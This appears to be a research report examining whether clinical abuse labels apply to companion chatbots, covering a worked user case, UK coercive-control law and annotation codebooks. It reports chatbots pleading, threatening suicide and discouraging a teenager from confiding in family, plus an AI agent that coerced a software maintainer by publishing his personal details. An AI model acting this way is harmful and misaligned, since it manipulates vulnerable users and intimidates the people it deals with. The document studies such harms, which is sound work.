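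In a likelier case between these two, the memory software loses notes every week. The chatbot might then contradict Mara twenty times in five months without anyone having planned it, and she could still come to distrust her memory. An annotator should therefore check what the chatbot says after each denial, because "you're imagining things" attacks her judgement, unlike "I have no record of that." The annotator should also check whether the chatbot accepts the correction when she pastes the old message into the chat.

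#### A study that labels single replies

The best-known claim that chatbots can gaslight comes from *Can a Large Language Model be a Gaslighter?* by Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They first had ChatGPT invent characters who brainstormed ways to make a fictional user think badly of himself. ChatGPT then wrote 2,000 conversations in which a psychologist carried out these plans. It also wrote the lines of the user, who started in a negative mood and was instructed to cooperate with the psychologist.

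To test a model, the researchers gave it part of one of these conversations and had it write the next reply. GPT-4 then scored the reply from 0 to 5 on eight scales. Two measured support and empathy, and the other six measured how likely the reply was to cause self-doubt, confusion, self-blame, anxiety, depression or low self-esteem.

The unmodified models did fairly well. Vicuna, the weakest of them, averaged 1.69 for self-doubt and ChatGPT averaged 0.81, where 0 means the effect is "absolutely improbable". Further training on the manipulative conversations lowered three open models' overall scores by 27% to 32%. These models remained about as safe as before on a standard set of dangerous questions, so a general safety test could miss the change.

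Li and colleagues define gaslighting as someone in a position of power making less powerful people doubt themselves, and add that it requires keeping the target's trust over the long term. Their scales measure neither power nor trust. They also had no real users whose self-doubt they could measure, so GPT-4 guessed the effect of each reply. Two people scored 248 of the replies as a check. Their rankings correlated at only 0.54 for self-doubt and 0.43 for confusion, where 1 would mean the same order. On all six negative scales, GPT-4 agreed with each person more closely than the two agreed with each other. GPT-4 therefore seems to guess about as well as a person does, but its guesses could still be wrong.

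The paper's opening example is also weak. A user who loves travel says he failed a maths test, and the model suggests his passion for travelling may have distracted him. Li and colleagues see a typical gaslighting intention in this. The remark may be tactless or true, but it gives him no reason to doubt his memory or perception.

A high score on the negative scales can therefore mean that readers expect replies like this one to feed self-doubt, but not that anyone was gaslit. In a later presentation of the work, Li and colleagues conclude that language models "can unintentionally gaslight". The tested models may not have intended to gaslight, but they were continuing conversations that ChatGPT had written on instructions to manipulate. The study gives little idea of how often a model would start gaslighting in an ordinary chat.

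Other researchers use "gaslighting" with the roles reversed. In *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026), it means that a user wrongly tells a model that its answer about a video is mistaken. Under this pressure, Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from about 66% to 24%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 67% to 61%. These results are useful for understanding how easily a model gives way to a user, but they don't help determine whether Mara's chatbot gaslit her. A search for "gaslighting" and "language model" will return both kinds of study.

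### Love bombing

Sydney's declaration of love to Roose was unusually intense for a first meeting, and he had not asked for it. Many companion apps, by contrast, let users choose a romantic partner. If a user makes that choice and receives a declaration of love on the first evening, an annotator shouldn't count it as love bombing, because the user asked for a romantic partner.

The popular sense requires an ulterior motive, which is hard to find in Sydney's case because Microsoft had tried to suppress the persona. The motive is easier to find in a complaint against Replika, which concerns the company's design. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a report from Durham and Swansea universities on chatbots and violence against women and girls, describes the complaint as a legal case challenging how the app allegedly sends "very emotionally intimate messages early on"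 to get users hooked.

This appears to be the complaint that three campaign groups filed with the US Federal Trade Commission in January 2025. Such a complaint asks the regulator to investigate a company, but doesn't establish that the accusations are true. If they are, the label "love bombing" would fit even in its stricter sense, because McGlynn and colleagues define it as a tactic for creating premature dependency and control.

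One user's logs can't prove that a developer designed a companion app to win users over with early affection. Warmth at the start is weak evidence by itself, because most businesses are nice to new customers. Better evidence would be an internal experiment that compared opening messages by how many users came back, or an instruction to be especially affectionate to new accounts. An outside evaluator could open several accounts with the same persona and compare the first week's messages with those in the third month. If the affection has faded by then, the developer may have designed the app this way, but if it stays constant, the companion is probably just effusive.

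### Emotional blackmail

Emotional blackmail requires a close relationship, so a chatbot's clingy goodbye after a few minutes of chat does not qualify. After months of nightly use, such a relationship may exist, and the label then fits if the chatbot has made a threat.

A chatbot can make a user feel guilty without making a threat. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, cite reports of companions saying that the prospect of deletion hurts or frightens them. Replika users have written of guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion. In a post from around 2022, one user wrote that his Replika's existence seemed to depend on him and that he didn't know how to make sure she would be all right without him. He had stopped talking to her for about a day because he couldn't face her. She had told him that she would be alone, but nothing in the post suggests that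 she demanded anything. Forward's concept would not cover his case, even though he may have felt as trapped as someone under threat.

A workable distinction is between what the chatbot says it will *feel* and what it says it will *do*. "It hurts when you go" appeals to guilt. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants tried to break up with her chatbot, it threatened suicide, which made an act the consequence of her leaving. Mara's chatbot has only pleaded, so the label does not fit on the known facts. That judgment would need reconsidering if the logs contained a message like "if you go now, don't expect me to speak to you tomorrow".

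#### Whether the chatbot must be able to carry out the threat

A chatbot can't kill itself, but that alone doesn't mean it can't threaten to. A robber with an unloaded gun threatens his victim, because what matters is what the victim believes. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the robber's victim thinks the gun may be loaded, whereas the participant was frightened even though she knew that her companion wasn't real. In that respect she resembled a film audience, which isn't threatened when a villain threatens the camera.

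Her reaction suggests that the ability to carry out a threat is a causal precondition, not a constitutive one. An empty threat can still put pressure on someone, though a threat the speaker can carry out usually exerts more. A chatbot can carry out some threats, such as turning cold or blocking a user.

Software that can act as well as write could do more. McGlynn and colleagues describe a case in which a human maintainer rejected an AI agent's contribution to a software project. The agent then searched the web for personal information about him and published a blog post designed to coerce him. The maintainer had no close relationship with the agent, so this was intimidation rather than emotional blackmail. A companion chatbot with access to a user's email could coerce a user who loved it in a similar way.

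In Forward's account of emotional blackmail, the blackmailer also wants the target to comply, and it is doubtful whether a language model wants anything. The companion's suicide threat therefore fits the label only in part. Without settling whether the model wants anything, an evaluator can report that the chatbot tied a threat to a demand, which anyone can check in the transcript.

### Traumatic bonding

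Dutton and Painter's concept of traumatic bonding requires unequal power and abuse that alternates with kindness. A user who depends on a chatbot may well be the weaker party, but if the chatbot is warm every night, there is no abuse and the bond is not traumatic in this sense. Constant warmth may keep the user there more effectively than alternating treatment, since it never gives her a reason to leave. If so, it would be a good explanation of her dependence.

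A companion chatbot's replies do vary from charming to dull, and a defender of the label could argue that such unpredictable rewards hold people's attention, as slot machines do. But the comparison with a violent partner also requires mistreatment, and a dull reply is not mistreatment.

Some companions come closer to fitting the label, such as the AI boyfriend that blocked its user until she won it back, and the one that apologised for its sexual advances and then resumed them. McGlynn and colleagues quote similar complaints from reviews of Replika, including one from a user who repeatedly told the chatbot that they weren't interested, but it "continued to make sexual advances". If such episodes alternate with tenderness for months, the pattern of treatment fits the label.

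The label also requires the user's attachment to have grown out of that pattern, which is much harder to show. People who complain about a chatbot or report it don't seem to be bonding with it through the mistreatment. A better test would be to follow users who keep using the chatbot, and measure their attachment before each bad episode and after each reconciliation. If it rose after the reconciliations, that would strongly support the label.

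The update in Mara's fourth month doesn't support the label, because a single change of personality is not alternation, and a companion that has become less familiar has not necessarily become cruel. If she misses the companion as it was before the update, grief describes her state better.

### Coercive control

McGlynn and colleagues list "You're leaving already?" as an example of coercive control by a chatbot. The line comes from De Freitas and colleagues' study of farewells, in which the user and the chatbot had exchanged only four messages, too few to establish a pattern of domination. Elsewhere in their chapter, McGlynn and colleagues make the more careful claim that such messages would be red flags between two people. That seems right, but a red flag is only a reason to read more of the logs.

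They also had little research to draw on. They reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls. Six of these were about Replika alone, and nine used data from 2023 or earlier.

After months of use, a chatbot could discourage a user from seeing her friends, ask where she has been and reply sulkily when she goes out. These are recognisable tactics of coercive control, but Evan Stark's concept also requires somebody who aims to dominate her. A model without aims does not meet that requirement, and neither does a company that has never heard of her. The label would fit if a person supplied the aim, for example if a man installed a companion app on his girlfriend's phone, instructed it to turn her against her sister, and read the conversations every night. He would be controlling her through the chatbot, much as Susan's partner used the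 telephone.

#### Isolation claims in two lawsuits

Two American lawsuits contain the most serious claims that chatbots isolated their users. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months to withdraw from his family and friends. In one message that McGlynn and colleagues reproduce, ChatGPT told him that for now it was "honestly wise to avoid opening up to your mom" about his pain. In another, it suggested that it knew him better than his brother did. In November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility for his death.

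Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to a Character.AI companion. She alleged, among other things, that he withdrew from his ordinary life as he used it more. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial tested her claims. Lord Clement-Jones presented an allegation as fact when he told the House of Lords on 16 April 2026 that a chatbot had "captured, coerced" the boy (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The claims in the Raine case are also allegations unless a court has ruled on them, which can be checked in the court record.

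If the quoted messages to Adam Raine are accurate and complete, they discourage a vulnerable boy from confiding in his mother, and an annotator could reasonably code that as isolation. But the messages don't show why the model produced them. A model that tends to agree with its users might produce such a message for a boy who already wanted to hide his pain. The message would be just as dangerous in that case, but it would not be an attempt to dominate him.

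*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes, at second hand, an earlier case in which a chatbot wrote "I feel that you love me more than her" to a man who later took his own life. The paper calls this an abusive romantic relationship. The remark is possessive, but a line or two can't show whether he gave up other people because of it.

#### Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act

In England and Wales, coercive control is a crime under section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, with a maximum sentence of five years. McGlynn and colleagues examine whether the offence could apply to a chatbot. The table lists the chatbot and the company separately because they fail to meet different elements of the offence.

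| What the prosecution must prove | The chatbot | The company |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant is "a person" | No, because a chatbot has no legal personality | Yes, since English criminal law normally counts a company as a person |
| It repeatedly or continuously engaged in controlling or coercive behaviour | Possibly, in a long-running case | Only if a court treats the chatbot's messages as the company's behaviour |
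| Defendant and victim were "personally connected" | Probably not | No |
| The behaviour had a serious effect on the victim | Possibly | Possibly |
| The defendant knew, or ought to have known, that it would | The question hardly makes sense | Possibly, if its records or tests had revealed the harm |

**Controlling or coercive behaviour.** A companion chatbot can easily meet the requirement of repetition, since it can plead or sulk every night. The Act doesn't define "controlling or coercive" any further, and according to *Defining control in law*, the courts have found it difficult to define the term themselves. The Family Survival Trust's *Coercive Control in Cultic Groups in the United Kingdom* (2025) quotes the government's definition of controlling behaviour: acts "designed to make a person subordinate and/or dependent", for instance by isolating them from support. A defence lawyer would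 question whether anyone designed the chatbot's messages to have that effect.

**Serious effect.** The victim must either have feared violence on at least two occasions or have suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially harmed her usual daily activities. Examples in official guidance include becoming isolated, anxious or depressed. McGlynn and colleagues write that chatbots have been shown to cause all of these through coercive control. That claim goes further than the evidence, which consists largely of correlations, modest effects in trials and allegations in lawsuits. An individual user could still prove a serious effect with medical records and testimony, but Mara would need to show much more than some late nights.

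**Personally connected** covers relatives, people who share parental responsibility for a child, people who are or were married, engaged or in a civil partnership, and people in an intimate personal relationship "with each other". McGlynn and colleagues think that only the last could conceivably apply to a chatbot, and that calling the bond personal or intimate is unlikely to succeed and may be inappropriate. The words "with each other" also suggest that both parties must be in the relationship. Mara may feel that she is in one, but the bond isn't mutual.

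**Knowledge.** The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the defendant wanted to cause harm, only that a reasonable person with the same information would have known the behaviour would have a serious effect. A company whose records showed users in distress could meet this test, but it is not in an intimate relationship with any of them. The chatbot has the nearest thing to a relationship with Mara, while the company has the legal personality and the knowledge, so neither meets the whole definition.

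#### Why the company is not liable instead

Companies are often liable as accessories to other people's crimes, meaning that they knowingly helped or encouraged the offender. A company can't be an accessory when a chatbot mistreats a user without anyone directing it to, because there is no human offender to help. A prosecutor would have to show that the company itself committed the crime.

According to McGlynn and colleagues, as of March 2026 this required finding an individual who had committed the crime and was senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind and will". This rule, called the *identification doctrine*, favours large companies, whose senior people are often far from daily operations, and it doesn't cover harm that results from a bad policy or culture.

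Parliament relaxed this rule for economic crimes in December 2023, making a company liable for a crime by a senior manager, according to HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to every offence on 29 June 2026. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains that a manager's seniority depends on real influence over decisions, not job title. Hargreaves's *Section 250* (2026) points out that a company can't defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures in place.

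The head of a companion app might therefore now count as a senior manager. But he must still have committed the offence, and section 76 requires him to be personally connected to the victim, for example as a husband or cousin. Unless he has such a connection to Mara, the reform makes no difference to her case. It could matter more for crimes such as harassment, which don't require a personal connection.

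*Vicarious liability*, which holds one party responsible for another's act, doesn't solve the problem either. English criminal law allows it in two situations. The first is when someone has delegated a legal duty to another person, but a chatbot isn't a legal person. The second is when the law attributes an employee's act to the employer, such as a shop assistant's illegal sale. A prosecutor would first have to prove that the chatbot had committed the crime, including any guilty state of mind it requires. McGlynn and colleagues add that the wording of offences such as section 76 suggests that Parliament meant liability to be personal.

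A civil claim may be more promising. A former customer sued British Gas over a series of threatening letters that a fault in its computer system had apparently produced, and the Court of Appeal held that the company could be liable for harassment. Nobody has yet established that this reasoning covers chatbots. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, find that neither American nor European law makes clear who is responsible for harm from companion chatbots. They also argue that the conversations themselves can make a user vulnerable, which laws protecting fixed groups of vulnerable people don't anticipate.

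#### The proposed offence and what Parliament did

McGlynn and colleagues propose a new crime, *dangerous deployment of an AI chatbot*. A company or person would commit it by releasing a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm, such as harm from messages that risk contributing to serious psychological injury. They compare it with dangerous driving and selling unsafe food, where creating the risk is itself the offence.

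The proposal avoids nearly every problem with section 76 because the prosecution would not have to prove a relationship or an intention to control anyone. A conviction would therefore show that a company had been careless with a dangerous product, which may be the more accurate accusation, but not that the chatbot had coercively controlled its user.

In spring 2026 Parliament considered a narrower idea, which was to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The Lords approved amendments to do this on 18 March (RPC, *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*). A speaker in that day's debate said that the police don't recognise a chatbot as a person and so have no perpetrator to pursue (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The government preferred to regulate AI services. MPs rejected the proposals in April (Figueiredo,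 *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*, 2026), and the Lords then voted 121 to 115 not to insist on them (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026).

The resulting Act gives ministers the power to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act, which sets duties for online services. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) notes that the new Act only lays the groundwork. In June 2026 a chatbot was still outside the Online Safety Act if it let people talk only to the chatbot, did not search several websites or databases for its answers, and produced no pornography. Many companion apps would meet that description. A lawyer should check whether ministers have used the power since.

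#### The campaign to widen section 76

Parliament loosened the relationship requirement in the Domestic Abuse Act 2021, which removed a condition that the two people live together. The Family Survival Trust, a British charity concerned with cults, wants to remove the limit to intimate and family relationships altogether. It surveyed 105 people about their experiences in 36 groups and found that the groups routinely used coercive control. Because the charity sought out people with such experiences, the survey can't show how common they are among members generally.

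Grendele, Flax and Bapir-Tardy (2023) argue in *Shunning from the Jehovah’s Witness community, is it criminal* that courts could apply the Act to some of these cases without a new law, by interpreting it to cover "family-like relationships". The Home Office has said the government has no plans to extend the offence, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

Widening the offence would help former cult members much more than chatbot users. A cult leader is a person who may well intend to control his followers, and often the only element of the offence missing is a family or intimate tie. If Parliament removed that requirement, a prosecutor in a case like Mara's would still have to identify a person or company that had engaged in the controlling behaviour.

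## How to write the preconditions into a codebook

None of the five clinical labels clearly fits Mara's case on the known facts. Her chatbot still pleaded with her to stay and denied something it had written, and an annotator who recorded only "no label fits" would lose both facts. The codebook's writer has to decide whether to put the preconditions in each label's definition, record them in separate fields, or leave them out.

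### Four rules

| Rule | What speaks for it | What speaks against it | What annotators must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: keep the clinical label with all its preconditions | The label means the same for chatbots as for people | Annotators can seldom check every precondition, and a chatbot may be unable to meet some of them | The whole history and the app's settings, and often the system prompt |
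| Act-only: label what the chatbot did, such as "denies an earlier statement" | It is fast and needs little context | A plea to a stranger and a plea to Mara get the same code | One reply for a plea; for a denial, also the message it denies |
| Separate fields: code the act and its context separately | The act stays on record even when the context is unknown | It takes longer, and many fields stay blank | One conversation for most acts; the history and settings for the context |
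| New term: coin a name for the chatbot version | It carries no requirements over from the clinical literature | Readers don't know the term, and rival definitions appear quickly | Whatever the new definition requires |

The strict rule suits a clinician writing a report or a lawyer preparing a claim, because their readers will take "coercive control" to mean what Evan Stark meant by it. But outsiders can rarely get some of the evidence the rule requires, such as the instructions a company gave its model, so coders will mark many conversations as undecided.

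De Freitas and colleagues used an act-only rule in their study of farewells. Their two coders judged only the reply that followed each goodbye, which is enough to compare how six apps handle goodbyes. Denials need more context. For *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five college students labelled manipulation in conversations among several people. They found anger and shaming fairly straightforward to label, but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. A reader who doesn't know the facts can't tell a false denial from a true one. This is easier with chatbot logs because an annotator can look up what the chatbot wrote.

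For most acts, a few turns of context may be enough. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, a model relabelled a fifth of the dialogues with 4, 8, 12 or 16 turns of context. Changing the annotator model changed the labels three to five times more than quadrupling the context did. A team coding acts would therefore probably gain more from better instructions than from longer excerpts. The result provides little evidence about relationships or dependence, because sixteen turns from one evening can't show what happened over five months.

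In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues used separate fields for a conversation's disempowerment potential, facts about the user, such as attachment, and signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message the AI had drafted. One of their scales, *authority projection*, could help annotators judge who holds the power. At the lowest level, the user treats the AI as a tool or a peer. Higher up, the user regularly ranks its judgment above their own, and at the top the user explicitly submits to it.

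The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would fail only when the human chose "severe".

Sharma and colleagues' "disempowerment potential" and Chen and Hiniker's "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns" are also new terms. A new term can acquire two meanings within a couple of years. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed "relational harm" for damage to a user's relationships with other people or to the user's ability to form them. Nguyen and colleagues, whose Taxonomy of Relational Risks codes reliance and harm separately, use the same term for any adverse outcome of dealing with the chatbot, including anger at it.

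Recording the act and its context in separate fields seems the best default, because a team can later combine the fields into a strict label or ignore the context and count acts. A team that recorded only "gaslighting: no" would have to reread the logs to do either.

### A sample entry

The entry below defines the act "denies an earlier statement". An annotator applies it when the chatbot denies writing something that the log shows it wrote. "I never said that" counts if the denied statement is in the log, but "I have no record of that" does not, and neither does correcting a user who has misquoted the chatbot. The pleading would have its own definition but the same context fields, so the table shows both acts.

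| Field | What the annotator enters | Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Act | What the chatbot wrote, how often, how the user replied, and whether it was role-play | Denied an earlier statement once; her reply is not known |
| Act | The same | Pleads with her to stay when she says goodnight; how long she then stays is not known |
| Relationship | Ongoing, not ongoing or not visible, with dates | Ongoing for five months, although the update in the fourth month may have interrupted it |
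| Dependence | What the user wants from the chatbot, and where else she could get it | Not known; she sees two friends once a month, but nobody has asked what she wants from the chatbot or whom else she can call |
| Holder of power within the conversation | User, chatbot, neither or not visible | Not visible until someone checks whether the pleading delays her |
| Holder of power over the companion | Provider, user or both | Provider, which changed the chatbot's personality |

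An annotator who sees only one reply must enter "not visible" for the relationship, never "not ongoing". Otherwise, a study of isolated replies would appear to show that chatbots plead mostly with users with whom they have no ongoing relationship.

The entry has no field for intent because coders can seldom infer it from a log. If the team obtains a system prompt instructing the model to keep users talking, they can attach it as evidence.

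The team then writes a short rule for turning the fields into labels. For emotional blackmail, the rule would require an ongoing close relationship, a demand and a threat, so Mara's entry is labeled no. For gaslighting, the label is no on Stern's account, because the entry records only one denial, and undecided on Kirk-Giannini's, because Mara's reply is missing. If the team later switches accounts, it only has to rewrite the rule.

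One annotator should code the act and another the context, because an annotator who has just read that a user is lonely may find an ordinary "don't go yet" more sinister than it is. Separating the two tasks also saves work, since the second annotator can code the context once for each user and revise it only when something changes, such as the model or the user's circumstances.

### What kappa measures

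Before relying on any of these codes, a team needs to know whether two annotators would apply them the same way. Suppose two annotators read the same 200 conversations, first with the act-only rule for denials and then with a strict definition of gaslighting. Each marks 40 conversations under the first rule and 10 under the second.

| | Both mark it | Only one marks it | Neither marks it | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
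|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-only | 30 | 20 | 150 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Strict | 4 | 12 | 184 | 0.94 | 0.905 | 0.37 |

The strict rule has the higher observed agreement, but most of that comes from conversations that neither annotator marked. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by handing out the same number of labels at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

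Under the act-only rule, each annotator marks 20% of the conversations. By chance, both would mark 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them and both would leave 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% unmarked, so they would agree on 68%. They agree on 90%, which is 22 points above chance. Perfect agreement would be 32 points above chance, and 22/32 is 0.69.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Under the strict rule, each coder marks only 5% of items, so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. The observed agreement of 0.94 is 3.5 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 9.5, which gives a kappa of 0.37.

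The label's *prevalence*, the share of conversations that receive it, falls from 20% to 5% because each precondition removes some cases. Of the 40 conversations with a denial, perhaps 20 come from users who have an ongoing relationship with the chatbot, and 10 of those contain repeated denials. The drop doesn't mean that the chatbot behaved better. Two teams applying different rules to the same logs could truthfully report 20% and 5%, so readers need to know the rule to interpret the rate.

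The strict rule's kappa is low mainly because the annotators disagreed about which conversations met the preconditions, not because the label is rare. If they had agreed on seven of their ten conversations instead of four, kappa would have been 0.68, almost the same as under the act-only rule. The label's rarity does make kappa unstable. One more shared label would raise it from 0.37 to 0.47 under the strict rule, but only from 0.69 to 0.72 under the act-only rule.

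With separate fields, the team can calculate kappa for each field and find where the annotators disagree. If they agree about the denials but not about the relationship, the team should rewrite the definition of a relationship.

#### Agreement in real studies

Annotators agree only moderately about manipulation even when they see a complete dialogue between people. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.43 in *SELF-PERCEPT* and 0.60 in *MentalManip* (2024), where three people decided whether each dialogue was manipulative.

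The choice of sample affects agreement figures. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) had a model apply 28 codes to 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. To check each code, they took ten messages that the model had flagged and ten random ones. People read each message with the three before it, and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61. Because the model had flagged half of the sample, most codes were far more common there than in the full logs. Oversampling is a sensible way to get enough examples of a rare code, but the resulting kappa can't be compared with one from unselected conversations.

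For the two most sensitive codes, two of the researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicide or self-harm, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violence towards others. A team using a strict label could also check every flagged message, since there would be few to read.

### Two published schemes

#### Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy

Zhang and colleagues collected 35,390 conversation excerpts from screenshots that 10,149 users had posted on Replika's main Reddit forum between March 2017 and March 2023, each with the user's post. Their first codebook drew on general lists of AI harms, which describe consequences such as financial loss. It fitted the material badly and left out manipulation and infidelity, so they rewrote it around what the chatbot did. This supports coding the chatbot's act first, because a screenshot shows what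 the chatbot wrote but rarely what happened to the user.

The final taxonomy has 13 behaviours in six groups. Two researchers tested it on 400 excerpts and reached a Cohen's kappa above 0.67 in every category. GPT-4o then coded most of the data, with a kappa of 0.66 against the human coding of a random sample of 2,000 excerpts. The researchers had found harmful behaviour in 454 (22.7%) of that sample, but the figure for the whole dataset was 29.3%, so GPT-4o seems to have applied the codes more often than the researchers would have. Neither figure measures how often Replika produced harmful behaviour, because users chose which conversations to post.

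The taxonomy also assigns the AI one of four roles, according to who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the AI took part:

| | The AI takes part directly | The AI encourages or allows it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI starts it | Perpetrator, as when it insults the user unprompted | Instigator, as when it brings up drug use as something cool |
| The user starts it | Facilitator, as when it offers to help a user drink too much | Enabler, as when it cheers on a user's suicidal remark |

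These roles help separate a chatbot that introduces a dangerous idea from one that goes along with it, but they do not show who holds power. A chatbot that insults a user would count as the perpetrator even if the user deletes it a minute later.

An excerpt also may not show who started a behavior. From the excerpt alone, Mara's chatbot would count as a perpetrator if its pleading were harmful, because nothing in her goodnight invites it. But if she had asked for a clingy companion when she set up the persona five months earlier, she would have started the behavior herself. An annotator would need the app's settings to check whether she had.

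#### Tan and colleagues' codebook

In *Agentic Relationship Harm*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) turned ideas from the clinical literature on coercive control, attachment and social influence into 13 labels for a model's output, including isolation, identity deception and "relationship exclusivity". They describe these as labels for a benchmark, not a clinical taxonomy.

The codebook covers AI that helps one person manipulate another. Half of its 110 test prompts are written from the view of an attacker, who might ask for help keeping someone "emotionally hooked", and half from the view of a victim asking how to set limits. The researchers tested an agent running Llama 3.2, a small model, on a local machine. Another model judged that the agent gave harmful help in 69% of the attacker's cases and 2% of the victim's.

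The labels fall under three headings: the target's vulnerability, the process of persuasion and the structure of power. The power heading covers tactics that create or exploit an imbalance, such as isolating someone or moving the conversation to a private app. An annotator can't use it to record who already holds power over whom. In the codebook's cases, the power is between two people, one of whom uses the AI as a tool. The scheme would suit the case of the man who sets up a companion app to turn his girlfriend against her sister. In Mara's case, the other party is the chatbot, so an annotator could use the isolation and exclusivity labels for what the chatbot does, but would need new fields for the context.

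Three people labelled 60 of the model's outputs:

| Label | Average agreement between pairs | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Protective intervention | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Refusal | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Alpha corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does. Tan and colleagues attribute the low alpha for harmful compliance to the difficulty of judging whether plausible relationship advice helps someone manipulate. That is probably part of the reason, but the annotators agreed no more often about protective intervention, which had a higher alpha. The two alphas differ because chance agreement was higher for harmful compliance, as it is when a label is less evenly split between yes and no.

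When labels have no context, a filter that relies on them can block replies to victims as well as attackers. They tested a filter that blocks replies with certain labels, without giving it information about who was asking. It blocked 38 replies to attackers and one to a victim, who had asked whether a chat partner's claim to be the only one who understood her was manipulative. The model's reply discussed the exclusive language, so it received the exclusivity label.

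*HRGuard* (2026) appears to use the same codebook for a larger benchmark of 1,000 dialogues, with five user messages in each. Five messages are enough to show a request escalating, but too few to establish an ongoing relationship.

### Four errors and their signs

#### Labels that stretch until they mean little

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that concepts of harm such as abuse, bullying and trauma had expanded over several decades to cover both new kinds of cases and milder ones. He called this *concept creep*. He did not think it was always bad, since a wider concept can draw attention to harm that people used to ignore.

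Clinical labels for chatbots can creep outwards, as when gaslighting covers programs as well as people, and downwards, as when it covers a single wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues' category of manipulation includes gaslighting and emotional blackmail, but their example is a Replika that asked for a necklace after the user said there weren't enough coins to buy one. They also give jealousy about a user's human relationships as an example of emotional blackmail, although jealousy alone contains no threat.

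A team that can't describe a near miss, a case that resembles a label but falls outside it, has probably stretched the label too far. For emotional blackmail, "It hurts when you go" would be a good near miss. Moore and colleagues gave each code up to 12 positive and negative examples, with reasons. Another sign of stretching is a rate that jumps after someone revises the definition, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

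#### Preconditions that no chatbot can meet

A codebook can also be so strict that no conversation could qualify. If it defines coercive control as requiring the chatbot itself to want to dominate the user, and the team believes that no language model wants anything, then the team will code every conversation "no" and gain nothing by reading 200 of them. The result could also mislead readers, who may take "no coercive control in 200 conversations" as a finding about the chatbot when it follows from the definition.

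Before labelling anything, the team can try to invent a conversation that would qualify for each label. If nobody can, the team should remove the label from the codebook or state which precondition it has relaxed. Recording each precondition in a separate field makes an impossible label easier to notice, because the same precondition will be unmet in every case. But a label with a count of zero isn't necessarily impossible. Threats of suicide by a chatbot, for example, may be too rare to appear in a small sample.

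#### Role-play that annotators take as sincere

Many people ask for fiction in which a character dominates them. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, analysed the descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular characters on Character.AI and found a power imbalance in 26%, an obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment in 18% and violence in 22%. In one description, a Korean pop star is a chief executive and the user is his assistant. An annotator who treated his orders as real would record domination, even though the user had chosen a story about a bossy man. The character's creator also writes its opening message, so a domineering first line may not have come from the model.

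Kieserman and colleagues' coders agreed well overall, with a kappa of 0.82, but found power imbalance harder to judge than unhealthy attachment, which often comes with words such as "jealous" or "obsessive". A team will probably need the most practice with the power fields in the sample entry.

Signs of role-play include actions between asterisks, third-person narration and a persona description that asks for the behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, but many conversations mix fiction with sincere talk. Despite many rounds of revision to help their model distinguish role-play from what users really meant, Moore and colleagues still report misclassifications. Sharma and colleagues describe users who called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. Some of this may have been role-play, but the pattern extended to money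 and physical safety, where role-play can have real consequences.

Annotators would exclude too much if they discarded all role-play. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Replika grabs the user by the hair and kisses them, the user types "STOP", and Replika asks whether it should stop. Once a user objects, the annotator should treat the chatbot's next message as sincere, even if the two were role-playing before.

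#### Users whom the codebook treats as ill

The last error is to treat ordinary behaviour as a symptom. All 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot, and all of them had shown signs of delusional thinking. This doesn't show that affection for a chatbot is a warning sign, because the researchers had selected logs that contained delusions and had no comparison group. Plenty of people are fond of a chatbot without believing anything strange.

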